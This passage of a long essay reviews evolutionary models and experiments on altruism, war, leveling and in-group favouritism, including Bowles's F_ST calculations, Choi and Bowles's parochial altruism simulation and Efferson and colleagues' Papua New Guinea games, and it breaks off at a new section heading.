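The right-hand side is the cost to the individual, after leveling, divided by the benefit to the group. Bowles compares the condition to Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with genetic difference between groups taking the place of relatedness. The condition is a little easier to meet in small groups, because altruists receive part of the benefit they give their group.

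Suppose that half of all people are altruists, and that they make up 64% of one group and 36% of another of the same size. An altruist who meets a random member of their own group has a 54% chance of meeting another altruist, while a selfish person has a 46% chance. F_ST is the difference between these chances, about 0.08, as Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz (2002) explain in *The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions*. Altruists can do well in the long run because they are slightly more likely than selfish people to meet other altruists.

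### A worked example

Bowles collected thirteen estimates of F_ST from foragers in Siberia, Africa, Australia and New Guinea. They ranged from 0.007 among neighbouring groups of !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian groups, with a median of 0.076. Genetic differences this large can arise between groups even though people migrate, partly because groups split along family lines. When Yanomamo villages in the Amazon broke apart after a quarrel, close relatives stayed together, so the new villages differed much more than they would have after a random split.

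Decisive wars are rare in the historical record, so the paper's supplement derives κ from smaller, more frequent losses. In five forager societies, gains and losses of territory averaged 16% per generation. If the winner of a conflict gains about 15% and the loser loses about 15%, the resulting difference in size matches what one would expect from one all-or-nothing contest every 6.7 generations. Including deaths in battle raises the frequency to one every 4.7 generations. Bowles used the lower frequency, rounded to κ = 1/7.

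Bowles estimated τ from data on food sharing. Among the Ache of Paraguay and several other forager peoples, about three quarters of food went outside the immediate family of the person who obtained it. Bowles chose a lower value, two thirds, because researchers probably study sharing where it is common. It is still a leap to infer how equally people reproduce from how equally they share food, since a man who shares his meat equally may have more offspring than his neighbours for other reasons.

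No data exist for λ. Bowles tried two values, one of which was ½. At that value, a group of altruists survives a contest three times in four, and a group with no altruists survives one time in four.

With F_ST = 0.076, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. With κ = 1/7 and λ = ½, 2κλ is 1/7. The altruist's reproductive loss after leveling, (1 − τ)c, must therefore be less than 0.082/7, or about 0.012. Without leveling, altruism can spread only if the altruist loses less than 1.2% of an ordinary member's offspring. With τ = 2/3, this limit triples to 3.5%, because leveling cuts each altruist's loss relative to everyone else to a third.

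The altruists in this model help a random member of their group, whether or not that member could repay them or take revenge. If human altruism evolved in this way, it could work like care inside the group, even towards people who are much weaker. It would also outlast the conditions that produced it. Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, calculates that if altruism reduced fitness by 3% and groups did not compete, altruists would take 150 generations, or nearly four thousand years, to fall from 90% of a group to 10%. Ending food sharing and monogamy would therefore have little genetic effect on people's generosity within a single lifetime.

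### Generous at home and hostile abroad

The 2006 model takes contests between groups as given. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) lets the frequency of war evolve together with people's behaviour. In its simulation, people inherit being either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Altruists contribute to a public good that their whole group shares. Tolerant people, unlike parochial ones, benefit from exchange with tolerant members of other groups. Only parochial altruists fight in wars, since selfish people won't risk their lives and tolerant people don't want to attack anyone.

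There are twenty groups, each with 26 members of breeding age, and a quarter of the members move to another group in each generation. Groups meet in pairs. The more parochial members they have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile. A hostile meeting turns into a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, the probability of war is 30%. If they do go to war, the larger force has a 65% chance of winning, and otherwise the war ends in a draw. In either case, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the larger force wins, three quarters of the surviving losers die as well, and the winners' children take over their land.

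*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation in which everyone starts out tolerant and selfish. Over many thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In one, most people are tolerant and selfish, 4% are parochial altruists, and about a quarter of the meetings between groups are hostile. In the other, two thirds are parochial altruists and three quarters of the meetings are hostile. The population stays in either state for a long time, but can switch between them in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

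Altruism and hostility to outsiders each die out without the other. Most people with both traits, called parochial altruists, would have more offspring if they behaved differently, even though their group would be more likely to be defeated. The traits survive because wars tend to break out between unequal groups, and the group with more parochial altruists to fight for it usually wins. The benefits of victory therefore go mostly to other parochial altruists.

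Larger groups or more migration make the warlike state less common, as expected from the F_ST condition. War in that state kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of what Bowles had estimated for early humans, so the state doesn't depend on unusually heavy killing.

In the simulation, wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of the population are parochial altruists, who share most generously within their own group and also fight other groups. When nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are more evenly matched and fight less often, though they remain hostile to each other. This peace ends when one group becomes clearly stronger and its parochial altruists destroy the weaker group.

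Some of this follows from how Choi and Bowles set up the simulation. It contains no trait for sparing a beaten enemy, so it can't show that mercy would have failed to evolve. In another version, the winners kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors, which favours parochial altruism even more. The peaceful state is selfish partly because group size is fixed, so generosity within a group helps it grow only through conquest. Efferson and colleagues, who did experiments with two peoples of Papua New Guinea, also found that competition between groups is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Choi and Bowles point out that nobody has found genes for either trait, and that teaching and experience can easily redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

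### How many people died in war?

For the 2009 paper, Bowles looked for every usable estimate of deaths in war among foragers. He defined a war as any event in which a coalition from one group tries to injure one or more members of another, which includes ambushes and revenge killings. Of the 34 sources he found, he kept 23, fifteen from archaeology and eight from ethnography. War accounted for 14% of adult deaths on average in both sets.

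The share of deaths caused by war varies widely around these averages. Fred Wendorf's excavations of a cemetery in Nubia, between 12,000 and 14,000 years old, suggest that 46% of the dead were victims of war, but the figure at another site nearby is 3%. Cybulski's study of 30 sites in British Columbia gives 23%, and Lambert's study of 28 sites in southern California gives 6%. Sereno and colleagues found no deaths from war at Gobero in Niger. Among living or recent peoples, the highest figure is 30%, from Hill and Hurtado's work on the Ache before they had regular contact with outsiders. Warner's figures for the Murngin of northern Australia give 21%, and Hiatt's for the nearby Anbara give 4%. Headland's study of the Agta in the Philippines gives 5%.

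Both kinds of evidence are biased, sometimes in opposite directions. Archaeologists are more likely to publish a burial site with many smashed skulls than one without signs of violence. But many wounds leave no mark on bone, and US Army surgeons in the Indian Wars reported that fewer than a third of the arrow wounds they treated had reached bone. We also can't tell from a skeleton whether the killer came from another group.

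Bowles then calculated the largest cost at which altruism could still evolve at these levels of violence. In Arnhem Land, the part of Australia where the Murngin and Anbara live, F_ST is about 0.040. For very large groups, the limit is 6.9% with the Murngin's death rate and 1.5% with the Anbara's. These limits assume no leveling, but they also assume selection between groups about eight times as strong as in the example above. With 14% of deaths due to war, κ is 0.28, about twice its earlier value, and λ is now 2, four times its earlier value. Whether altruism needed leveling depends heavily on λ, which, as Bowles admits, nobody can measure.

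### Were those deaths really from war?

Fry and Söderberg (2013) disagree with this picture of foragers. In *Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands*, they studied 21 mobile forager societies drawn systematically from a standard sample of the world's cultures. In more than half the lethal events, the killer acted alone. Almost two thirds of the events were accidents, executions within the group, quarrels between families or personal disputes, for example over a particular woman. They concluded that most killings were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were acts of war.

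In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles replied that Fry and Söderberg had wrongly attributed to him the claims that war was prevalent among mobile foragers and pervasive in human evolution. He had asked whether violence between groups was frequent enough to affect how people evolved. Fry and Söderberg counted events, so a raid that killed ten people would count the same as a single murder, whereas Bowles counted deaths. His definition of war also includes some revenge killings that others would call feuds. He included settled foragers because people in the distant past probably lived on rich coasts and rivers too. Singh and Glowacki make a similar argument about early inequality. The executions in Fry and Söderberg's sample do not support Bowles's argument, but some of them may be the kind of killing that Boehm described.

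Glowacki's *Myths About the Evolution of War* describes a wider debate about how old war is. Some researchers believe that it goes far back and probably shaped human evolution, while others see it as recent. Both sides rely on evidence from other animals and recent foragers, but neither kind of evidence can settle the matter. Chimpanzees kill members of other groups, but bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, are not known to do so. Recent foragers have often lived next to farmers or under governments, which can provoke wars or suppress them. Fry has also written about "peace systems", groups of neighbouring societies that do not make war on each other, such as the tribes of the upper Xingu in Brazil. They show that hostility between neighbours is not inevitable, but we can't tell from them how common such arrangements were in the Ice Age.

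For one kind of altruism, the frequency of war matters less than this argument suggests. Bowles imagines altruists whose only sacrifice is to fight. They have a 20% chance of dying in a war that their group wins, and everyone in the group dies if it loses. If half of all wars are won, the altruist's sacrifice is c = 0.1κ. κ then cancels out of the condition, because more frequent wars raise the warrior's sacrifice and the group's benefit in the same proportion. With λ = ½, such courage spreads if F_ST/(1 − F_ST) exceeds 0.1 without leveling, or 0.033 with τ = 2/3. Bowles's median F_ST of 0.076 makes this ratio 0.082, between the two thresholds. Courage in battle could therefore evolve under leveling even if wars were fairly rare, though more slowly. People who share food every day, however, give something up in peacetime too, so their kind of altruism does need frequent contests.

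### The comparison with chimpanzees

A more damaging objection is that many of the groups behind Bowles's median F_ST lived too far apart to have fought each other, as Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011) point out in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*. Some of the estimates also came from genes that people inherit only from their mother or only from their father, which can be misleading where mainly women or mainly men move between groups.

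Langergraber and colleagues used genes inherited from both parents instead. They compared 25 pairs of chimpanzee groups living within 20 kilometres of each other with hundreds of pairs of human groups on the same land mass, up to 500 kilometres apart. Even with this generous limit, F_ST between forager groups averaged 0.005, and only one pair in about 250 reached Bowles's benchmark. The fourteen pairs that belonged to different peoples and spoke languages from different families averaged 0.013, still slightly below the chimpanzees' 0.014.

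The following table puts these averages into Bowles's condition, with κ = 1/7 and λ = ½ as before.

| Groups compared | F_ST | Largest cost without leveling | Largest cost with τ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, Bowles's median | 0.076 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Chimpanzees | 0.014 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Foragers with unrelated languages | 0.013 | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| All pairs of forager groups | 0.005 | 0.07% | 0.22% |

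If the lowest figure is right, the highest cost at which altruism can evolve is only about a sixteenth of what Bowles calculated. Altruism would still evolve, but only in forms that require so little sacrifice that they hardly count as altruism. Small groups don't change this. In groups of 32 with leveling, and with b = 0.05 as in Bowles's calculations, the limit rises from 0.22% to about 2%. But the helper gets back the first 1.8 percentage points of that cost as a member of the group, so that part isn't altruism by the biologists' definition.

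The low figures may exaggerate the problem. Langergraber and colleagues used highly variable stretches of DNA, and Bowles had already noted that such data probably lead to underestimates of F_ST. Langergraber and colleagues preferred another measure of genetic difference, which doesn't have this defect. On that measure, too, forager groups differed less from one another than chimpanzee groups did, or about as much when counting only forager groups with unrelated languages. The exact limits in the table are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the species holds up fairly well.

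Chimpanzees pose a problem for any theory that traces human altruism to war. Deadly attacks between groups account for about as many adult deaths among chimpanzees as among people in traditional societies, and perhaps more. If war between genetically different groups made humans altruistic, it should have made chimpanzees altruistic too. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) likewise argues that any theory of morality should explain why other species did not become moral, or not to the same extent.

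There are several possible replies. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* (2013) presents a model in which cooperation becomes more advantageous once it is common. Two species with similar genetic differences between groups could then remain at very different levels of cooperation, because one happened to get past the stage where cooperators are too rare to prosper. Langergraber and colleagues allow that a single isolated population with an unusually high F_ST might have been enough. They also point out that newcomers usually adopt the customs of the group they join, which keeps groups culturally different even when their genes mix. Bowles agrees that competition between groups acts more strongly on learned behaviour than on genes.

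This last reply may well be right, but it changes what we should expect of people today. A custom of sharing can spread or disappear within a few generations, whereas a genetic disposition takes thousands of years to do so. Culture can also redraw the boundary of the group. *Warriors, Levelers, and the Role of Conflict in Human Social Evolution* (Bowles, 2012) gives the example of nationalism, which helped Florentines and Romans stop seeing each other as foreigners.

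### Where did leveling come from?

Leveling is the obvious difference between humans and chimpanzees, and Bowles relied on it in 2006. But it may already require the altruism it is supposed to explain. Someone has to share the meat and stand up to the man who keeps too much, and doing so can leave that person worse off. According to Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd accepted that leveling could explain why human altruism remained stable, but thought it "not yet clear" whether it could explain how altruism began. Langergraber and colleagues repeat the objection and note that Bowles's 2009 model no longer included leveling.

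Bowles and colleagues had proposed an answer in 2002. They treat leveling as a convention, a practice that each person does better by following as long as most others follow it. A hunter who refuses to share may face ostracism, so even a selfish hunter shares. In their simulations, leveling spreads through learning and altruism through genes, and both can become common together because groups that have them win more conflicts. Bowles reports that when leveling can't evolve in the simulation, natural selection produces a selfish species, except under assumptions that don't fit the evidence.

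This shows that leveling could last, but Bowles and colleagues deliberately leave out why people follow the convention. If the reason is ostracism, someone must do the ostracising, which takes effort and benefits everyone else. Gavrilets's bystanders offer a better starting point. They keep a bully from getting richer because his gains reduce their own share of offspring. They have no altruistic motive, so leveling could begin among selfish individuals and later make altruism less of a disadvantage. However, Gavrilets's result needed coalitions that fight very effectively, which is a demanding condition too. If this account is correct, the balance of power within the group came before altruism and made it easier for altruism to evolve.

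### Needing partners for food

The psychologist Michael Tomasello traces altruism to foraging together rather than to war. On his interdependence hypothesis, early humans came to rely on food they could get only by working together, such as large game. People who needed hunting partners had a reason to keep them fed and healthy, and those who took too much of the catch had trouble finding partners. People therefore came to care about their partners and learned to share fairly with them. This concern extended to everyone with the same language and customs only later, as groups grew and competed.

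Suppose that one hunter gains s for every unit that the other gains, because a stronger partner brings in more meat for both. If helping takes c from the helper and gives the partner b, the helper gains overall when sb > c. This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with the helper's stake in the partner in place of relatedness. The account requires no genetic differences between groups and no wars, so Langergraber's objection doesn't apply to it. The helping isn't altruism in the evolutionary sense, since the helper benefits in the end, though the helper may still feel real affection. The account works less well for large groups, where each person has only a small stake in most of the others.

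Evidence from apes doesn't clearly favour either account. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* (2020) tested how well chimpanzees and bonobos inform group members of a threat. Chimpanzees did better, as the interdependence hypothesis predicts, because they collaborate in groups more often. The difference seemed to come from motivation rather than intelligence, which the hypothesis had not predicted. But chimpanzees are also more territorial than bonobos, so the result fits the war theory as well, and a comparison of only two species can't separate the two explanations. A review, *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022), adds shared care of the young as another possible origin of human cooperation. It considers chimpanzees a useful test of the war theory because their groups compete intensely, although they don't raise their young cooperatively.

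The two accounts make different predictions about unequal partners. If war between groups produced altruism, people should help members of their own group, even weak ones with nothing to offer, and care less about outsiders. If interdependence produced it, people should help anyone they need, including outsiders, and a party that becomes strong enough to manage alone should lose interest in its old partners as its stake s in the formula falls towards zero. Tomasello's account is therefore more relevant to the commenters' worry about imbalances of power, and Bowles's to the worry about the edge of the group. Both accounts could be partly true, since early humans may have needed both allies against other groups and partners for hunting.

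### Hierarchies can win wars too

In Bowles's 2012 account of prehistory, war and leveling together favored altruism. Bands that shared food, decided by consensus and restrained domineering members kept their altruists, and bands with many altruists won wars. Bowles sees a similar process in European history. Seven centuries ago Europe had about 500 sovereign bodies, including city-states and leagues of pirates, and by the First World War fewer than thirty remained. The surviving national states were better at raising taxes and armies, which required willing subjects. In many of these states, the law came to protect the weak against the strong.

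But Bowles grants that war doesn't always favour equality. For all their cooperation, forager bands were "no match for" the hierarchical farming states, and later the industrial ones, that destroyed them. A state can feed many more soldiers than a band and can force unwilling people to fight. Competition between groups favours whatever traits help a group win. Among small bands without stored wealth, those may have been generosity and equality, but once states existed, a well-organised hierarchy could defeat a cooperative band.

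Altruists also don't have to be in charge of the groups that win. In Bowles's model with λ = ½, a group of 32 altruists has a 75% chance of surviving a contest. Replacing one of them with a selfish leader lowers the chance only to about 73%, and if the leader is good at organising the others, the group may end up stronger than before. Such a leader also has more reason to start wars, because the leader can take much of the plunder while others die in the fighting. As long as the leader doesn't father too many of the next generation's children, the followers can go on sharing among themselves, and their altruism can survive. Wars between groups may therefore have favoured people who were loyal to a ruler as much as people who refused to have one.

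## Two peoples of Papua New Guinea, and cooperation that stops at the group's edge

Bowles's theory needs groups that differ from one another, but Langergraber's measurements suggest that forager groups hardly did. A rival theory does not need such differences. Early humans lived in small groups and dealt with the same people again and again, so it was usually worth being helpful. On this theory, the human mind came to treat any new acquaintance as the possible start of a long relationship, which is why people are generous even to strangers they will never see again. Someone who is needlessly kind to a passing stranger loses little compared with what they could lose by cheating a person they will meet again.

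Both theories predict that people will cooperate within their own group and be selfish outside it, so this pattern can't show which theory is right. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, looked for a finer difference between the theories' predictions. They simulated evolution under each theory separately and then under both at once, and had members of two peoples in Papua New Guinea play the same game.

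### A game of doubled gifts

In the experiment, each of two players starts with five kina, the local currency. The first mover can give any part of this to the second mover, and the experimenter doubles the gift. The second mover can then give any part of their own five kina to the first mover, and the experimenter doubles that too. If the first mover gives x and the second gives y, the first ends up with 5 − x + 2y and the second with 5 − y + 2x.

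If both players give everything, each ends up with ten kina. If neither gives anything, each keeps five. If the first mover gives everything and the second gives nothing, the first has nothing and the second has fifteen. When the pair play only once, the first mover can't respond to what the second mover does, so a selfish second mover gives nothing back. A selfish first mover who expects this gives nothing either.

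In the simulations, each individual inherits the size of its opening gift and a rule for responding to its partner's last gift. The main kinds of rule are listed below, with example amounts.

| Rule | Reply to a gift of 0 | Reply to a gift of 5 | What two such players end up giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reciprocity | 0 | 5 | The same as the opening gift |
| Escalating | 3 | 5 | Everything |
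| De-escalating | 0 | 2 | Nothing |
| Ambiguous | 3 | 4 | An amount in between |

Replies to gifts between 0 and 5 lie on a straight line between the reply to 0 and the reply to 5. An ambiguous player returns more than a stingy gift but less than a generous one.

### Why repeated dealings failed alone

The first simulated history has forty groups of 24 individuals, who play 100 times with a partner from their own group. Generous escalating players often spread at first, but cooperation always collapses later if ambiguous strategies can arise by mutation.

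The collapse begins when more forgiving players become common by chance. This can happen because, when everyone gives everything, nobody finds out how a partner would reply to a smaller gift. An escalating player who would answer a gift of nothing with three kina then behaves exactly like one who would answer it with one kina, so natural selection barely favors either one.

Forgiving players are easy to exploit. Someone who gives one kina less saves that kina but loses twice the amount by which the partner's reply falls, so giving less is profitable if the reply falls by less than half a kina. The escalating player in the table lowers its reply by only 0.4 kina. If it plays the ambiguous player repeatedly, it ends up with only 8.3 kina per game, while the ambiguous player gets about 10.2, slightly more than the ten that two escalating players would each get.

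Ambiguous players don't stay common either, because they reply generously to people who give little. Against the de-escalating player in the table, the ambiguous player gets 4.3 kina per game and the de-escalating player gets 10.2. The ambiguous player would have done better if neither had given anything. De-escalating players therefore take over, and gifts shrink to almost nothing.

Increasing the number of games from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, and cooperation remained very low even when the gifts quadrupled in value. Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues ruled out ambiguous strategies, a restriction they think has no biological justification. Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity doesn't reveal this weakness because it compares players who either cooperate fully or not at all. Leverage over a partner can deter open cheating without stopping a gradual decline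 in generosity.

### Why group competition failed alone

In the second history, each individual plays once with a member of their own group and once with a member of a neighbouring group. The two groups sometimes compete, and the richer one is more likely to win and replace the other. This competition could be a war, a contest for resources, or the spread of one group's culture.

Cooperation within groups evolved only under a delicate combination of conditions. No more than a third of each group could move away each generation, or the groups became too similar. The outcome of a competition had to depend very strongly on which group was richer. People also had to move before they played the game. If they moved afterwards, they took the gains from their old group's cooperation with them, so the generous group was no longer much richer when it competed.

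When a cooperative group replaces its neighbour, the new group next door is descended from it and just as cooperative. If the two then compete, neither has an advantage. Efferson and colleagues conclude that to decide whether war favoured cooperation, we need to know which groups fought each other and who was killed, as well as how often early humans fought and how many died. The dispute between Bowles and his critics over death rates is therefore less decisive than it seemed.

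### Why the two worked together

The third history is the same as the second, except that people play repeatedly with partners from their own group. Cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, including some with high migration where neither mechanism worked alone. The paper calls the effect super-additive because cooperation often far exceeded the sum of what the two mechanisms produced separately.

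Repeated dealings make generosity possible within a group but don't protect it from ambiguous strategies. Competition between groups provides some protection, because a group in which generosity has begun to decline becomes poorer than one where it hasn't, and is more likely to be replaced. Competition therefore doesn't have to create cooperation among selfish people, which is harder, as it does in the second history. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Efferson calls cooperation under repeated interactions "a fragile state" that group competition stabilises.

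The groups still have to differ somewhat. In the simulated populations, 4% to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. This is close to Bowles's median for genes but far above Langergraber's 0.5%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because natural selection acts on the strategies in the simulation but probably doesn't act on most of the DNA that Langergraber measured. Still, the combined theory may need more genetic difference between groups than early groups had. This is less of a problem if people learned their strategies from others in their group.

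The simulated individuals evolved to open with small gifts to outsiders and to de-escalate, because games with outsiders contributed little to their reproductive success. Selection kept their opening gifts low but hardly affected their replies to large gifts from outsiders, and those replies drifted to middling amounts. This is closer to indifference than to hostility, but the game could not have revealed hostility, since the worst a player could do was give nothing. In Choi and Bowles's simulation of parochial altruism, by contrast, hostility to outsiders was one of the inherited traits.

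People in the third history meet members of their own group repeatedly but meet each outsider only once. The simulation therefore can't show what would have evolved if people had traded with the same outsiders every year.

### What Ngenika and Perepka players did

The Ngenika and the Perepka are gardening peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Their territories were about 30 kilometres apart. Each knew of the other, but nobody remembered any fighting between them. Efferson and colleagues chose the area because state institutions have little influence there. Bernhard had lived there for fifteen years and spoke Tok Pisin, so the team could run the experiment in a language the players knew well.

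Each player received five kina, worth about half of a high daily wage for a labourer. Players knew which people their partner belonged to but never learned who the partner was, and each pair played only once. The second mover stated a reply to every possible gift, from zero to five kina, before learning the actual gift.

First movers gave much more to their own people. For any given amount, the odds of giving more than that were about six times as high when the partner was an insider (odds ratio 6.3). Thirty-six first movers had an insider as partner and 37 had an outsider. Second movers also treated insiders better, whatever the size of the gift they had received (odds ratio 4.7). They tended to return more than an insider had given them and less than an outsider had. Of the three simulated histories, only the combined one reliably predicts this pattern.

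The second movers' decisions are better evidence of motives than the first movers'. A first mover gains from giving an extra kina if it raises the reply by more than half a kina, so even a selfish person might give a lot to insiders, expecting them to reciprocate. A second mover had nothing to gain by returning money, because the partner could not retaliate or find out who had been stingy. Yet second movers returned money to insiders and, in smaller amounts, to outsiders. Something other than the partner's power over them must have motivated them, such as care, a sense of fairness or a habit formed in lasting relationships.

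The experiment is weaker evidence about human evolution. It involved fewer than 150 participants from two peoples. They had spent their lives dealing with their own people and probably had little contact with the other, so they could have learned to trust insiders more, regardless of how selection had shaped their ancestors. The match with the simulation supports the combined theory, but a theory about learning might predict the same behaviour.

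### How large is the preference elsewhere?

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined the results of many experiments on cooperation with insiders and outsiders. They measured the difference in cooperation as d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For each d, the table also shows the chance that a randomly chosen person dealing with an insider gives more than one dealing with an outsider. The last row uses a standard formula to convert the odds ratio from Papua New Guinea into d.

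| Experiments | d | Chance of giving more to the insider |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the meta-analysis | 0.32 | 59% |
| Those where players did not depend on each other, such as dictator games | 0.19 | 55% |
| Those where players did depend on each other, such as social dilemmas | 0.42 | 62% |
| First movers in Papua New Guinea | about 1.0 | 76% |

The average preference is modest. If group membership made no difference, the chance would be 50%. The preference in Papua New Guinea was about three times the average. This may be because people there rely on their own group for protection that a state provides elsewhere, but small experiments can also exaggerate an effect.

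In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other can only accept the result, so the preference for insiders that remains, 0.19, probably reflects care or a norm of looking after one's own group. The preference roughly doubles when each player's result depends on the other's choice. It is also stronger when both players know they belong to the same group than when only one of them knows. A good part of the preference therefore seems to come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return, since simply liking insiders more wouldn't depend on whether they knew about the connection.

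The preference is also widespread. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own nation, from other nations and from unidentified places. People cooperated more with compatriots than with the other partners, to a similar degree across nations and whether or not other people could see their decisions. According to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, the difference was significant in 39 of the 42 countries.

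Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) reanalysed these data in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* and found that 48% of participants cooperated more with compatriots than with others, 32% cooperated less with compatriots, and 20% made no distinction. Some people probably fell into the first two categories by chance, because they varied their choices without thinking about nationality, but favouring insiders is clearly a tendency with many exceptions.

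### Favouring insiders or harming outsiders

A person who gives eight units to an insider and five to an outsider may like insiders, dislike outsiders, or both. Researchers can test this by including a stranger whose group is unknown. If the stranger also gets five, the person favours insiders without treating outsiders worse than people in general. Balliet and colleagues found that the evidence overall supports favouritism towards insiders rather than a wish to disadvantage outsiders.

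Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr tested this in another way in *Beware of the Others?* (2006), again in Papua New Guinea, with Ngenika and Wolimbka players. One player received ten kina and decided how much to give to a second player, who had no say. A third player had five kina and could spend up to two of them on punishing the first. Each kina spent took three from the first player. The researchers varied which of the three players came from the same group.

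The third player punished selfishness most when an outsider had short-changed an insider. Punishment was somewhat lower when all three players belonged to the same people, and much lower when the victim was an outsider, whichever people the selfish player came from. When both of the other players were outsiders, third players mostly passed up the chance to harm one, even though they could spend one kina to destroy three of the selfish player's and had the selfishness as an excuse. They protected insiders, and punished selfish insiders less than equally selfish outsiders.

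The players who divided the money anticipated this. They expected leniency from a punisher of their own people and were more often selfish when they had one. Recipients had no leverage, so their treatment depended partly on whether someone who could punish was on their side. Even so, some players shared and some punished in every combination. Bernhard and colleagues called the pattern parochial altruism, but it lacks much of the hostility to outsiders that the term implies in Choi and Bowles's model. The pattern is also hard to explain with theories in which cooperation evolved because selfish groups died out, since those theories don't explain why people would enforce fairness among outsiders.

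In a larger study, Romano and colleagues found that people can be harsher to insiders. They had 12,863 people from 51 countries play a contest in which an attacker and a defender each have ten units. Each secretly decides how many to spend and loses those units. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender has left. People spent more against compatriots than against foreigners or strangers, both when attacking and when defending, though the researchers had expected them to be gentler with compatriots. Across this study and three smaller ones in Kenya and the United Kingdom, the differences averaged d = 0.19 for attack and 0.17 for defence.

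In one of the British studies, participants also played a trust game, which resembles the game of doubled gifts. They sent and returned more money to fellow citizens than to foreigners, although they also attacked fellow citizens more. Romano and colleagues found almost no relation between how hard a person competed and how much that person cooperated. The extra attacks on fellow citizens appeared when people thought resources within their group were scarce, perhaps because people compete mainly with those who want the same jobs and land.

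Relations between the groups made surprisingly little difference. In Kenya, Romano and colleagues compared the Luo and Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict, with the Kamba and Luhya, whose history is more peaceful. The results did not depend on that history. In *Are strangers just enemies you have not yet met?*, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2022) found that in-group bias in three natural groups depended on how homogeneous the group was, not on its relations with other groups. In experiments in Ethiopia, people showed concern for insiders and none for outsiders, whether or not the groups were enemies.

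Most of this evidence points to indifference rather than hatred, but indifference can still be dangerous. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, list what makes an individual more likely to join a fight against another group, including plunder, status, concern for one's own side, fear of being attacked and a wish to hurt outsiders. Concern for outsiders makes joining less likely. Someone who has no such concern can join without hating anyone. A man can join a cattle raid because he wants cattle and his friends are going. Experiments with small stakes also tell us little about what people do when they are frightened or have lost relatives in an attack, and revenge killings suggest that some people do then want to hurt outsiders.

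### Where the edge of the group lies

The boundary between insiders and outsiders varied widely across the studies above. For a Ngenika player, an insider was another Ngenika. In the 42-nation study, an insider could be any of many millions of compatriots, nearly all of whom the participant would never meet. In the Kenyan study, a Luo participant treated a Kikuyu as an outsider, while in the 51-country study the same two people would have been compatriots. Whatever psychology people inherited from small bands evidently doesn't limit their sense of who is an insider to groups of that size.

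People can also form new groups quickly. *Mere Membership* (Dunham, 2018) reports that children show in-group bias from an early age, and that people favour their own group even when membership means nothing beyond the label. *Toward a computational theory of social groups* (Pietraszewski, 2021) proposes that people understand groups in a conflict by the roles individuals take in encounters between three parties. For example, someone who defends you against an attacker is on your side, whatever their origins. If that is right, alliances can move a group's boundary even when everyone's ancestry and language stay the same.

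Shared identity has the most direct support. Nations themselves formed as shared identity widened, as in Bowles's example of Italy. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* examines whether it can widen further, so that people identify with the whole world in competition with their national identity. Its discussion of the 42-nation results suggests that people can be loyal to a state whether it is a superpower or politically fragile. So a group need not be very successful for its members to favour one another.

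Marriage also moves the boundary. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, a third or two thirds of each group moves to another group in every generation, and newcomers count as insiders on arrival. Real newcomers also keep relatives in the group they left. A woman whose daughter marries into a neighbouring village may have grandchildren there, to whom she is related by one quarter. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping them when they gain more than four times what she loses. She then has reason to care about people in that village, whether it is stronger or weaker than her own.

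Trade can turn outsiders into people one meets again. In the game of doubled gifts, giving one kina gets the partner two, so Nowak's condition requires a better than even chance of another meeting. A trader who comes back every year easily satisfies that condition. Hume thought justice spread between societies in much this way. But Efferson and colleagues' results suggest that repeated dealings alone would not sustain generosity over evolutionary time. Trading partners who already know how to cooperate at home have an easier task, since they only need to apply the same habits to new people. None of the experiments above varied how much two groups traded or intermarried, so they can't show how large these effects are.

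Groups may make peace before their members care about each other. De Dreu and Triki report that in most conflicts between groups of social animals, including humans, the defenders are strong enough to avoid defeat. Both sides then lose by fighting, and human groups sometimes settle for an exchange that gives each a share of what they were fighting over. Such a settlement rests on each side's leverage, like the bargains Hobbes described between individuals. But it also allows visits, trade and marriages, through which people may come to care about the other side. The peaceful neighbours of the upper Xingu show that such arrangements can exist between separate peoples.

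The group within which people cooperate can also shrink. Kenyans share a state, but elections have often divided them because leaders have historically represented particular ethnic groups. According to Romano and colleagues, civil conflicts in Kenya since 2008 have killed more than 1,500 people and driven up to 400,000 from their homes.

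## Experiments and models in which one player is stronger

The partners in the Papua New Guinea games had equal means, but real partners often differ. One may be richer or more productive, punish more harshly, decide last, or find it easier to leave. Experimenters have varied most of these differences separately, with very different results.

### Rich and poor partners

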